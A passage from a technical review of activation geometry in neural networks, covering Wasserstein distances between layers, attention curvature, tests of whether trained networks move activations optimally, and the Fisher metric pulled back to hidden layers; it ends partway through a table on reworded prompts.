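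Projection makes the estimate possible but discards more of the movement at some layers than at others. In Pythia-160m, the 16 directions kept 65% of the token-specific squared movement at the last layer, but only 17% between layers 6 and 7. A profile computed in the projection can therefore exaggerate the movement at one layer relative to another.

Using the same tokens in both layers avoids the problem of unmatched samples, but it can make solving a large optimisation problem unnecessary. If every token moves less than half the gap to its nearest neighbour, its own destination is the closest one available. The optimal coupling therefore pairs each token with itself, and W₂ equals the root mean squared displacement, which can be computed directly by subtracting each token's activations in one layer from those in the other.

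*Sliced Wasserstein distance* projects both clouds onto a random direction, sorts the projected points, computes the one-dimensional transport cost, and averages over many directions. Multiplied by the number of dimensions, the average squared cost is a lower bound on W₂². The bound is sometimes loose, but it equals W₂² when the whole cloud shifts or expands uniformly. Sorting is fast enough that Quemy could use every token type and 2,000 directions, so there were no separate samples to correct for. A variant, max-sliced distance, uses only the direction along which the clouds differ most. *LaCoOT* (2024) uses this variant as a training penalty that brings neighbouring blocks of a network closer together, with the aim of reducing the network's depth.

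The other common remedy is entropic smoothing, which adds a penalty to the cost:

min over π of Σ π(i, j) ‖x(i) − y(j)‖² + ε KL(π ‖ independent coupling).

The independent coupling sends each point's mass evenly to every destination. The penalty favours spread-out couplings, and the Sinkhorn algorithm quickly finds the best one by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the table. The penalty makes the estimate more stable but biases it. As ε grows, the transport cost from the square to itself rises from 0 towards 4, because each corner comes to send a quarter of its mass to every corner. In general, the cost approaches the squared shift of the mean plus the total variance of both clouds. The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects for this bias by subtracting half of each cloud's cost to itself.

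When the two clouds come from different groups of texts, randomly shuffling the group labels is a simple way to check how much of the distance is due to a difference between the groups. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports an average Wasserstein distance of 1.02 between its distributions for genuine and hallucinated answers, and 0.34 with shuffled labels. The groups do differ, but about a third of the measured distance would have appeared even if they didn't.

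### Profiles across depth

Computing the distance between each layer and the next gives a profile of the whole network. Some researchers have found that this profile is U-shaped in trained transformers, with a large distance in the first layers, a long stretch of small ones, and another large distance at the end. They call the three parts encoding, refinement and decoding. In untrained networks, they found that the distances were high and erratic throughout. They also found that the entropy of the activations (a measure of how evenly a cloud spreads over its directions) fell after the first layers and rose again near the end. They took this as a sign that the trained network compresses its input before producing an answer.

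The pattern of distances across layers may well be real, but it does not justify the labels "encoding" and "decoding". A large W₂ means that the cloud of activations moved or changed shape between the two layers. Encoding, decoding, or a mere change of scale could each produce it.

The shift of the mean is the easiest alternative to compute. In Quemy's cloud, which has one averaged point per token type in the full 768 dimensions, this shift contributed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much squared movement as everything else at seven of the 12 transitions in Pythia-160m, so it must account for at least 60% of W₂² there. It made up 99% of the movement at the last layer, so the high right-hand end of a U-shaped curve could come almost entirely from adding one vector to every token. At the transition from layer 3 to layer 4, however, the ratio was only 0.3, and the mean alone would have missed most of the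 movement.

A single token can also produce the whole U. In many language models, the first token's activation becomes far longer than any other, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these massive activations appear within one layer. Suppose that 99 tokens in a text each move by 1 and the first token moves by 1,000. The mean squared displacement is then about 10,000, compared with 1 without the first token. Optimal transport cannot avoid this large displacement, since every coupling must send some mass to the distant point. If the first token's activation then stays the same through the middle layers, it adds nothing to the distances between them. When it shrinks back near the end, it produces the second peak.

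Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found almost this sequence of events. They ran about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The length of the first token's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first five layers, and the entropy dropped at the same point. In the last layers the lengths evened out again. To test the cause, they removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

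The same mechanism would help explain why untrained networks differ from trained ones. An untrained network has neither the large first-token norm nor the low entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that, in two Pythia models, these features appeared together after about 1,000 steps of training.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also divide the network into three phases, which they call mixing, compression and refinement, with boundaries at about 20% and 85% of the depth. They have independent evidence from attention patterns, so the phases may be more than a side effect of one long vector. But a plot of the length of the first token's activation would show the same boundaries without optimal transport. The transport profile is evidence about the rest of the text only if it keeps its shape after the analyst removes that token or rescales all tokens to the same length. Such controls can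 change a conclusion. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared 16 models using a summary of CKA across depth, and only Gemma-3-12b fell on the opposite side of their reference value from the rest. Rescaling the tokens alone moved it to the same side as the others.

Two other studies report Wasserstein distances between layers, but not between the clouds of activations themselves. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) computes distances between persistence diagrams, which record the clusters and holes that appear and vanish as one links points over longer and longer ranges, and finds larger distances around the early blocks and the final layers. Two clouds can have the same diagram and still lie far apart. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) apply a softmax to each single activation and compute a Wasserstein distance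 between the results at different layers. Features computed from the activations were the most useful group for detecting hallucinated answers, but that group also included cosine similarities, so the result does not show how much the Wasserstein distances contributed.

### Curvature and contraction in attention

Wasserstein distance can also describe what happens inside a layer. An attention head gives each token a set of weights over the tokens it reads from, and the weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Khan (2026), in *The Geometrical and Topological Signature of Transformers*, treats a head as a rule for moving at random from token to token, and measures its *Ollivier-Ricci curvature*. For tokens x and y at distance d(x, y), with attention distributions μ(x) and μ(y), this is

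κ(x, y) = 1 − W₁(μ(x), μ(y)) / d(x, y).

If two tokens are 10 apart and their attention distributions are 4 apart, κ is 0.6. If the distributions are 12 apart, κ is −0.2. *HELM* (2025) uses the same formula on graphs and explains that random walks from the two starting points draw together when κ is positive and separate when it is negative.

The formula is useful because measurements on pairs of tokens give a bound for all distributions over those tokens. If κ is at least 0.6 for every pair, the head shrinks the W₁ distance between *any* two such distributions to at most 40% of what it was. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) had earlier studied the Wasserstein contraction coefficient of attention, which is a worst-case ratio of this kind. Khan estimates the low end of the range of curvatures in a trained model and directly tests whether heads bring random distributions closer together.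 In GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, attention became more contractive with depth. Loops in the cloud of tokens became shorter-lived, while its coarse clusters persisted.

The direct test is a strength, because a bound based on most pairs of tokens guarantees nothing about the rest. But the share of attention that goes to the first token, a much simpler quantity, might show the same trend. Suppose every token gives 90% of its attention to the first token. Any two attention distributions then share at least 90% of their mass, so a coupling has to move at most the other 10%. If the remaining tokens are all about 10 apart, W₁ is at most 1 and κ is at least 0.9, whatever the text is about. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that heads in their models did concentrate on the first token once its activation became very long. Plotting the first token's share of attention, or recomputing the curvature without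 the first token, would test whether this concentration explains Khan's trend.

An attention head can bring its outputs closer together while the residual stream that receives them continues to spread, so contraction in attention does not mean that the layer cloud shrinks. Sarfati and colleagues found that the cloud in GPT-2 medium stretched further after every layer, which is compatible with Khan's result for the same model.

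## Do trained networks move activations as optimal transport would?

Every layer maps one distribution of activations to another, so every network transports its activations in a trivial sense. A stronger, testable claim is that a trained network does this at the lowest possible transport cost, sending each activation where an optimal transport map would send it.

### Efficiency and the Brenier map

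Quemy measures how close a layer comes to the lowest cost with a ratio:

efficiency = W₂² / mean squared displacement.

The numerator is the smallest displacement possible under any pairing of the two clouds, and the denominator is the displacement under the pairing the network produced. An efficiency of 1 means that no other pairing has a smaller displacement. Doubling every coordinate of the square has an efficiency of 1. Rotating the square by 90 degrees has an efficiency of 0, because W₂ is 0.

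Brenier's theorem says that, under mild assumptions, exactly one map achieves the lowest cost, and that it is the gradient of a convex function. For a linear map x → Ax, this means that A must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Stretching along perpendicular directions qualifies, but rotating does not. Peyré gives a condition that every such map T satisfies:

(T(x) − T(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y.

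If the product is negative for some pair, x and y can exchange destinations and lower the total cost. Having no such pair is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. The 90-degree rotation gives a product of 0 for every pair of corners, so exchanging two corners' destinations doesn't lower the cost, but reassigning all four at once reduces it to zero.

Some researchers make a bolder claim, that the network as a whole carries its activations along a Wasserstein geodesic. On such a path each point travels in a straight line at constant speed, x(t) = (1 − t)x + tT(x), where T is the optimal map from the first cloud to the last. Efficient layers don't guarantee this. If three layers each rotate the square by 30 degrees, each layer has an efficiency of 1, because every corner goes to the nearest available position. Together they rotate the square by 90 degrees, with an efficiency of 0.

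### Least action in residual networks

A residual layer computes x + v(x). If the steps are small, a stack of such layers approximates a continuous flow, with depth as time and v as velocity. Benamou and Brenier proved that W₂² equals the lowest kinetic energy (the mean squared speed, added up over time) of any flow that carries the first cloud onto the second. So if training favours low energy, it may also push networks towards the geodesic.

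Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, trained nine-block image classifiers from many kinds of random starting weights. On both MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, the networks that moved their activations less had higher test accuracy. This comparison between networks does not show that any of them produced its own final cloud of activations with the least possible movement.

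They also prove that among the maps that solve a task, one with the lowest transport cost is an optimal transport map. The proof takes a final cloud that a classifier can separate and uses the lowest-cost map onto it. But each input must also land in the part of the cloud that matches its label. Suppose inputs at −1, 0 and 1 on a line have the labels yes, no and yes. The lowest-cost map on a line preserves order, so the "no" input stays between the two "yes" inputs, and no single threshold can separate them. Any map of the line that solves this task must change the order of the inputs, so it can't be an optimal transport map.

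Gai and Zhang (2021) make the boldest claim in the title of their paper, *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*. Their argument relies on weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights. Small weights produce small steps, so the penalty puts an upper bound on the energy, but this does not establish how close the energy is to its minimum.

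For each network, they also computed the optimal transport assignment of inputs to outputs and counted how often it matched the network's own pairing. On MNIST, the two agreed for 96% of inputs. The results for a ten-block network on CIFAR-10 are less favourable to the claim.

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Inputs matched | Straightness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 68% | 3.79 |
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 83% | 3.90 |
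| 0.005 | 82.9% | 2% | 2.70 |
| 0.01 | 88.5% | 1% | 2.25 |

The straightness score is 1 for a straight path, and ten steps at right angles to one another would score 3.16. With more weight decay, the paths became straighter and the network more accurate, but its pairing moved far from the optimal one. In a second design, with five blocks at each of four sizes, every input matched the optimal pairing at every size without weight decay. With the weight decay setting that gave the best accuracy, an average of 76% matched. Weight decay therefore doesn't seem to produce the matches.

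High match rates may need little explanation, because the test uses the same inputs on both sides. Suppose that 4,000 activations come from a 768-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and that a layer adds random noise about twice as long as the activations. Swapping the destinations of two activations would improve the matching only if the product in Peyré's condition were negative. That product averages about 1,540 with a standard deviation of about 140, so essentially none of the eight million possible swaps would help. The layer would therefore match on every input even though it only adds noise.

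The match rate in this example is high because the output still contains a copy of the input. Gai and Zhang's "plain" networks, which have no residual connections to pass on such a copy, scored close to 0. The gap between residual and plain networks may be due almost entirely to this copy. Real activations occupy fewer effective dimensions than the Gaussian, which would weaken the effect.

A penalty on weights can even favour indirect paths. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, study "leaky" residual networks, in which each layer keeps only part of its input and must use its weights to rebuild the rest. The penalty for rebuilding is larger when the activations occupy more dimensions, so the total penalty has one term that favours short paths and another that favours low-dimensional activations.

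In very deep networks the second term dominates. The optimal network quickly moves activations into a low-dimensional arrangement, keeps them there for most of its layers and quickly moves them out again at the end. In one experiment the target function mapped 20 dimensions to five and back to 20, and the trained networks learned the five-dimensional bottleneck. Ordinary residual networks do not leak, but Jacot and Kaiser show that one with very large outputs is equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs.

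### Tokens as interacting particles

Another line of theory concerns a different cloud, made of the tokens in a single text. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues treat these tokens as particles on a sphere that attract one another through attention. In their simplest model, token i moves with velocity

dx(i)/dt = P( Σ w(i, j) x(j) ), with w(i, j) = exp(β x(i) · x(j)) / Σ exp(β x(i) · x(k)).

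The first sum is over all tokens j, and the sum in the denominator is over all tokens k. P removes the part of the vector that points along x(i), which keeps the token on the sphere, and β controls how strongly the weights concentrate on nearby tokens. With two tokens at right angles and β = 1, each token's weight is 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other. The projection removes the token's own contribution, so each token moves towards the other at a speed of 0.27.

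With many tokens, this attraction quickly produces a few clusters, which then merge very slowly into a single point. Geshkovski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ALBERT XLarge, a trained model whose layers all share the same weights. They ran one Wikipedia paragraph through it and found that, as depth increased, more pairs of tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. Running the model for 48 layers instead of its usual 24 strengthened the effect. The result is encouraging for the theory, but it comes from one paragraph and a model that fits the theory's assumptions unusually well.

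The same team's earlier paper, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), also assumes weights that do not change with depth. Most of this theory leaves out MLPs, and the model in the textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) also leaves out normalisation and the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) adds the mask and proves that the tokens still collapse to a point for one simple choice of weights, although several clusters can last for a very long time first. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, study similarly long-lived states in the limit of very many tokens.

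Tokens can avoid collapse with other weights. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) constructs a stable arrangement of three tokens in a plane, each at least 90 degrees from the others. Whether tokens collapse depends on the query and key matrices, which determine how much tokens attend to one another, as well as on the value matrix, which determines what information passes between them.

Clustering is also weak evidence of optimal transport. If all the tokens end at one point, every pairing has the same cost, so the overall efficiency is exactly 1 whatever route the tokens took.

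### Attention as steepest descent

Some versions of attention do have a precise connection with Wasserstein distance, through *Wasserstein gradient flows*. Such a flow moves a cloud to reduce some energy as steeply as possible, with step size measured by Wasserstein distance. The path it takes is seldom a geodesic, which is the shortest path between the starting and ending clouds.

Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, showed that whether attention is a gradient flow depends on how it normalises its weights. Suppose the unnormalised weights are 4 and 1 for the first of two tokens, and 1 and 1 for the second. Softmax makes each row add up to 1:

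| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1, softmax | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Token 2, softmax | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token 1, Sinkhorn | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Token 2, Sinkhorn | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Under softmax, token 1 receives a total of 1.3 and token 2 receives 0.7. The Sinkhorn algorithm makes the columns as well as the rows add up to 1, so dividing the resulting table by the number of tokens gives a coupling.

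Sander and colleagues proved that Sinkhorn attention is a Wasserstein gradient flow and that softmax attention is not. The proof assumes infinitely many layers with the same weights, no MLPs, and a value matrix fixed by the query and key matrices. Peyré describes a special case in which the velocity of softmax attention is the gradient of a function. At each instant, no other motion would then produce the same change in the cloud of tokens with a lower mean squared speed. Softmax attention is still not a gradient flow in this case, and ordinary training does not impose the required relation between the weights.

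Sander and colleagues also found that the column sums of softmax attention matrices moved towards 1 during training in three models, which handled images, translation and three-dimensional shapes. In a language model with a causal mask, the columns can all sum to 1 only if every token attends only to itself. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it contributes 1 to its own column, and the sum stays at 1 only if no later token attends to it. The same argument then applies to the second token, and so on. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that many heads instead concentrate their attention on the first token.

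### Solving transport problems and penalising long paths

A transformer can also compute an optimal transport plan without moving its own activations optimally. *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers* (Daneshmand, 2024) gives explicit weights for a transformer that takes two sets of n points in a specially designed prompt and approximates the optimal pairing between them. Each layer uses two attention heads to take one step of gradient descent on an entropy-smoothed version of the problem. The error bound is proportional to n^(3/2) / √depth, so keeping the same bound for twice as many points takes eight times as many layers.

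In this construction the coordinates of the points never change. The layers update only two extra numbers per row of the prompt, and the answer appears in the attention weights. The result is about what a transformer can calculate, and is not evidence about how activations move in an ordinary model.

Karkar and colleagues trained networks to take short paths by adding a penalty on total squared displacement to the training objective. The penalty raised average accuracy from 56.4% to 70.0% with 100 MNIST training images, but barely changed it with 500. It also raised accuracy from 91.5% to 91.9% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and from 73.0% to 76.1% for a larger network on CIFAR-100. Quemy cites OT-Transformer, a 2025 design by Kan, Li and Osher that applies a similar penalty to transformers.

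These gains suggest that ordinary training produces some unnecessary movement. We can't infer from them whether the original networks moved their activations suboptimally, because the penalty can also change the final cloud to one closer to the start.

The architecture can't settle the question either. *Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers can approximate a very broad range of maps between distributions. Optimal transport maps are only a small part of that range, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model has learned one.

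### A direct test on two language models

Quemy tested Pythia-160m and the larger Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers. The main experiments use the averaged cloud, which has one point for each distinct token. They follow the procedure from the previous section, with 16 directions and separate samples of 4,000 tokens.

Using separate samples avoids the problem with Gai and Zhang's test. If a layer adds noise as large as the activations, and the activations are Gaussian before and after it, the efficiency is only 0.17, but matching the same inputs would make the layer look perfectly efficient.

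Quemy also removes the shift common to all tokens, because it can hide inefficiency in the token-specific movement. At the last layer of Pythia-160m, the transport cost of the shift is about 99 times that of the token-specific movement. Including the shift would therefore raise an efficiency of 0.86 to (99 + 0.86) / 100, or about 0.999.

Quemy calibrates the method on movements known to be optimal, such as a uniform expansion. These give readings between 0.92 and 1.13 instead of 1 because the correction for sampling error is imperfect. The table shows all the transitions whose token-specific cost the method could resolve, which were four of 12 in the smaller model and five of 24 in the larger.

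| Transition | Efficiency | Reading for an optimal movement | Agreement with optimal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160m, 0 to 1 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| 160m, 3 to 4 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.59 |
| 160m, 10 to 11 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 160m, 11 to 12 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 410m, 0 to 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 410m, 5 to 6 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.59 |
| 410m, 6 to 7 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 410m, 22 to 23 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
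| 410m, 23 to 24 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

Eight of the nine transitions are consistent with the lowest possible transport cost, to a precision of 10% to 15%. The exception is the last layer of Pythia-160m, whose cost is 16% to 37% above the optimum. Quemy puts the excess over the optimum at 14% to 27%, but those percentages are the share of the layer's own cost that a better pairing would save. The upper figure in each range comes from a separate lower bound of 0.73 on the efficiency.

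Most middle layers move their tokens too little to judge their efficiency, so Quemy also compared token clouds several layers apart. The efficiency was 0.97 from layer 3 to layer 9 of the smaller model, and 0.96 from layer 4 to layer 20 of the larger. Blocks of layers are worth checking separately because efficient layers can add up to an inefficient block, as the three small rotations of the square show.

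The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the network's token-specific displacements and the optimal ones, which tests the map itself. A value of 1 means that the two sets of displacements fall in the same order. In both models the agreement is highest at the last layer, where the typical angle between the two displacements is only about 18 degrees.

The first layer of Pythia-160m has almost the lowest possible cost but the worst agreement with the optimal map in the table. This can happen when a layer greatly enlarges a cloud of activations. Suppose points are typically 1 unit from the centre before the layer and 30 after it. A random pairing costs about 1² + 30², or 901, and even the best pairing costs at least (30 − 1)², or 841, so a random pairing would have an efficiency of at least 0.93. Running the cost test on shuffled pairings would show how much of each result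 comes from this growth.

### What training and a linear map explain

Quemy repeated the test on Pythia-160m at three points in training. Agreement at the last layer was 0.64 before training, 0.67 after 4,000 steps and 0.86 at the end. Agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.77 at the second-to-last layer but fell from 0.52 to 0.37 at the first. Training therefore does not push every layer towards optimal transport, and an explanation based on a general preference for short paths would have to account for the drop at the first layer.

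The starting value of 0.64 is surprisingly high for a network that has learned nothing. Quemy's explanation uses the optimal map between two Gaussians that have the same means and covariances as the two clouds:

T(x) = m₁ + A(x − m₀), with A = Σ₀^(−½) (Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½ Σ₀^(−½).

Here m₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance before the layer, and m₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance after it. If the two clouds spread along the same perpendicular directions, T stretches or shrinks each direction by the ratio of the spread after the layer to the spread before it. A linear map of this kind explains 97% of the untrained last layer's token-specific movement. Some agreement is unsurprising, because this map is optimal for the Gaussians by construction, whereas a general linear map might rotate the cloud and be far from optimal.

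After training, the linear map explains only 39% of the movement at the last layer of Pythia-160m. The other 61% still agrees closely with optimal transport (rank correlation 0.83), and stretching the cloud cannot account for that agreement. In Pythia-410m, the linear map explains 90% of the last layer's movement, and the remainder is too small to test. The larger model's high agreement may therefore only reflect its last layer stretching the cloud along a few directions. With one model of each kind, we can't tell whether the nonlinear part disappears with scale or is peculiar to the smaller model.

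Averaging over contexts also raises the measured agreement. When each appearance of a token is a separate point, agreement drops from 0.89 to 0.74 at the last layer of Pythia-160m and from 0.80 to 0.50 at the layer before it. The model predicts from these individual activations, so the lower numbers are more relevant to what it computes. The cost results for Pythia-410m come from one random sample of tokens, whereas those for the smaller model come from three.

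All the efficiencies describe movement within the 16 chosen directions only. At the first layer of Pythia-160m, these directions contain only 30% of the token-specific movement. A layer could be efficient in these directions and still rotate the cloud of activations in the remaining 752 dimensions.

### How much low cost tells us

As the previous section showed, movements that are small compared with the gaps between points are optimal. Rotating the square's four corners by 30 degrees has an efficiency of 1, but the same rotation of 12 points spaced evenly around a circle has an efficiency of 0, because every point lands where another point started. The same layer function can therefore look optimal or not depending on how densely the points fill the space.

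This matters for a residual network, where each layer makes a limited change to the vector it passes on. The middle layers of Pythia-160m would probably pass as optimal in a test that used the same tokens on both sides, but Quemy's stricter test is inconclusive.

We also can't infer what a layer computes from its low transport cost. Two layers from earlier sections both compute whether the square's coordinates have the same sign. The layer that adds a tenth of their product as a third coordinate has an efficiency of 1, which is optimal, while the layer that swaps corners A and B has an efficiency of 0, the lowest possible.

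Quemy suggests that if a layer follows the Brenier map, an analyst could replace it with a fitted version that takes less compute, since a single convex function determines the whole map. One could test this by comparing the model's next-token predictions with and without the replacement. A map fitted to averaged tokens in 16 dimensions is unlikely to be enough, because the prediction depends on the full activation in its context.

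## The Fisher metric pulled back to hidden layers

Transport cost depends only on where the activations go, so it is the same whether or not later layers use the coordinates that changed. The Fisher metric instead measures a small change in an activation by how much it alters the next-token probabilities.

### From KL divergence to a metric

Let z be the vector of scores for all the tokens, and p = softmax(z). Suppose an edit somewhere in the network changes the scores by a small vector δ. Since log p(i) = z(i) − A(z), with A(z) = log Σ exp(z(j)), the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones is

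KL = A(z + δ) − A(z) − Σ p(i) δ(i).

The derivative of A with respect to z(i) is p(i), so to first order the increase in A equals Σ p(i) δ(i) and everything cancels. This had to happen, because KL divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is the bottom of a bowl. The second derivatives of A form the matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ p(i) (δ(i) − m)², with m = Σ p(i) δ(i).

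F is the Fisher information metric, written in terms of scores. The squared length of a step δ is δᵀFδ, and the KL divergence is about half of that. This squared length is the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same number to every score is therefore a step of zero length, and changing only the score of a very unlikely token is a step of nearly zero length.

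With a vocabulary of two tokens, only the difference between their scores matters, and F reduces to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the tokens. For a step of 0.5 in the score difference, the estimated KL divergence is ½ × 0.25 × 0.5², or about 0.031, when the tokens are equally likely, and about 0.0012 when one of them has a probability of 0.99. The exact values are 0.0309 in the first case and 0.0011 or 0.0015 in the second, depending on the direction of the step.

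An analyst who is free to choose a metric can make almost any path look short, as noted earlier, but there is much less freedom here. By Čencov's theorem, a classical result, the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that depends only on the local shape of the probabilities and stays the same under any recoding that loses no relevant information (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026, *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*). For example, splitting a token into two interchangeable copies with half the probability each doesn't change any Fisher length, but it does change the straight-line distance between the vectors of probabilities.

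### The cost of a step at a hidden layer

To use the metric at a hidden layer, we follow a small change δ in one activation up through the network. The layers above turn it into a change Jδ in the normalised final activation, where J is their Jacobian, and the unembedding matrix U turns that into a change UJδ in the scores. Substituting this into the formula for KL divergence gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ and H = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U.

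G is the pullback of the Fisher metric to the hidden layer. H is the softmax Fisher matrix, which equals the covariance of the rows of U, with each row weighted by its token's probability. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) gives a short proof.

G is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at the starting point, even though J describes the layers in between only to first order. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses the metric to trace predictions back to input tokens, explains why the curvature of those layers adds no extra term. The network's second derivatives multiply the first derivative of the KL divergence, which is zero at that point.

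The Fisher metric can distinguish networks that the earlier measures cannot. Suppose a network rotates the square by 90 degrees and then uses the first coordinate as the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". Every corner then has a score difference of 1 or −1, so p(1 − p) is 0.197. Pulled back through the rotation, the metric is 0.197 for the second coordinate of the original square and zero for the first. In a second network that applies the same rotation but uses the second coordinate for the score difference, these two values are swapped. The points, displacements, CKA and Wasserstein distance are the same for both networks.

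The pulled-back metric can also pick out small but important coordinates. In an earlier example, a layer added a third coordinate equal to a tenth of the product of the first two, which barely registered in angular CKA. If the score difference is ten times that coordinate, the metric is about 20 along it and zero along the other two.

An analyst can build G one layer at a time, starting from H at the top. If J(ℓ) is the Jacobian of the step from layer ℓ to layer ℓ + 1, the chain rule gives

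G(ℓ) = J(ℓ)ᵀ G(ℓ+1) J(ℓ),

a recursion that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive in *FishBack*, a paper on steering. If a layer doubles every coordinate, for instance, the metric below it is four times the metric above it, because a step below the layer arrives twice as long. In a language model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, the recursion works with one activation per layer at the last position of the text. A change at an earlier position also spreads to later tokens through attention, so there h(ℓ) has to include the activations at all the affected positions.

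With the recursion, we can also compare layers without deciding in advance which linear maps to ignore. If a layer's activations are stretched or rotated and the next layer's weights undo the change, G changes so that every corresponding step keeps the same length.

"Fisher metric" more often refers to a metric on a network's weights. That metric measures how the outputs change when the weights change, usually averaged over many inputs, and researchers use it to improve training and to decide which weights to remove. The pullback metric measures how the outputs change when an activation changes and the weights stay fixed, so it has a different value for every activation. For GPT-2 small, the metric on the weights would be a matrix with about 124 million rows, while the pullback metric has 768.

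Some papers introduce the pullback metric but measure something else in their experiments. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use the metric to argue that a language model's activations need not suit sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their experiments relate the autoencoders' errors to the dimension and curvature of each layer's cloud of activations. They measure dimension and curvature in ordinary Euclidean terms and say they never compute the Fisher metric, so their results are not evidence about Fisher geometry.

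### Directions that cost nothing

A true metric gives every nonzero step a positive length, but G usually doesn't. Its rank cannot exceed the rank of J, the width of the network, or one less than the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of two tokens the rank is at most 1, so a 768-dimensional layer has at least 767 independent directions in which a small step produces no KL divergence to second order.

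With a full vocabulary, the width is usually the tighter limit. A nine-token message to GPT-2 small enters the network as 9 × 768 = 6,912 numbers, while the final activation from which the model predicts the next token has only 768. At least 6,144 directions in the space of messages therefore have zero length. Many of the remaining directions have close to zero length. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the effective number of directions in G was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11.

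Just before the final normalisation, for example, a step that only lengthens the activation has a Fisher length close to zero. A direction with zero Fisher length at one activation may have a positive length at another, because J and p both depend on the activation. The metric also describes only the prediction used to compute it. A direction with no effect on the next token may hold information that affects the prediction ten tokens later, so zero length does not mean that the information is useless.

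### Longer steps

G approximates the KL divergence accurately only for small edits, and real edits are often large. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of the favoured token in a two-token vocabulary from 0.99 to 0.01, the difference between the tokens' scores changes by 9.2. The metric at the starting point gives an estimated KL divergence of 0.42, but the true value is 4.5. The estimate is too low because the metric is 25 times larger halfway through the edit, where the two tokens are equally likely.

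Confident predictions make this a common problem. If we multiply the decisive coordinate of the square by ten before the final step, the metric along it drops from 0.197 to 0.0045, even though that coordinate still determines the answer at every corner. The output probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the coordinate barely affect them.

An analyst can do better by adding up many short steps and recomputing the metric at each one. The length of the straight segment from h to h + δ is

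length = ∫ √( δᵀ G(h + tδ) δ ) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

In the two-token example the length is 2.74, and half its square is 3.76, much closer to 4.5.

In more than one dimension, the distance between two activations is the length of the shortest path between them, so the length of the straight segment is only an upper bound. Suppose the score difference is x² + y², which depends only on a point's distance from the centre of the square. Corners A and C then produce the same prediction. The straight segment from A to C has length 1.73 because it passes through the centre, where the prediction is different. The prediction stays the same along the circular arc from A through B to C, centred on the square's centre, so the arc's length is zero, and so is the true distance. The KL divergence estimated from the metric at A alone would be 3.4.

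The distance between two activations under the pulled-back metric also has a lower bound. Every path between them maps to a path of the same length through the space of predictions, so it must be at least as long as the shortest path between the two predictions p and q, which has length 2 arccos(Σ √(p(i) q(i))). Computing this bound only requires running the model on both activations. If the straight segment between the activations is much longer than the bound, either a shorter path exists or every path is long.

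Two neurons can respond very differently even when a local metric has exactly the same value for both at every point. Azeglio and colleagues compare two neurons whose response curves are equally steep and whose noise is equal. One neuron's response keeps rising as the stimulus increases, while the other's rises to a peak and then falls. Their Fisher information is the same everywhere, but the second neuron gives the same average response to two stimuli on opposite sides of its peak.

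### A test on reworded prompts

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested how well these lengths match real changes in output by pulling the metric all the way back to the embeddings of a prompt. They used two models, GPT-2 small and the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B, and wrote 200 messages like those customers send to a bank's chatbot. For each message they made 50 versions by replacing one token with a near neighbour in the model's embedding space. Including the original messages, this gave 10,200 prompts per model and 1,275 pairs of prompts within each family of versions.

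For every pair, they compared several distances with the symmetric KL divergence between the model's two predictions for the first token of its reply. The table gives the rank correlation within each family, averaged over the 200 families.

| Distance between two prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
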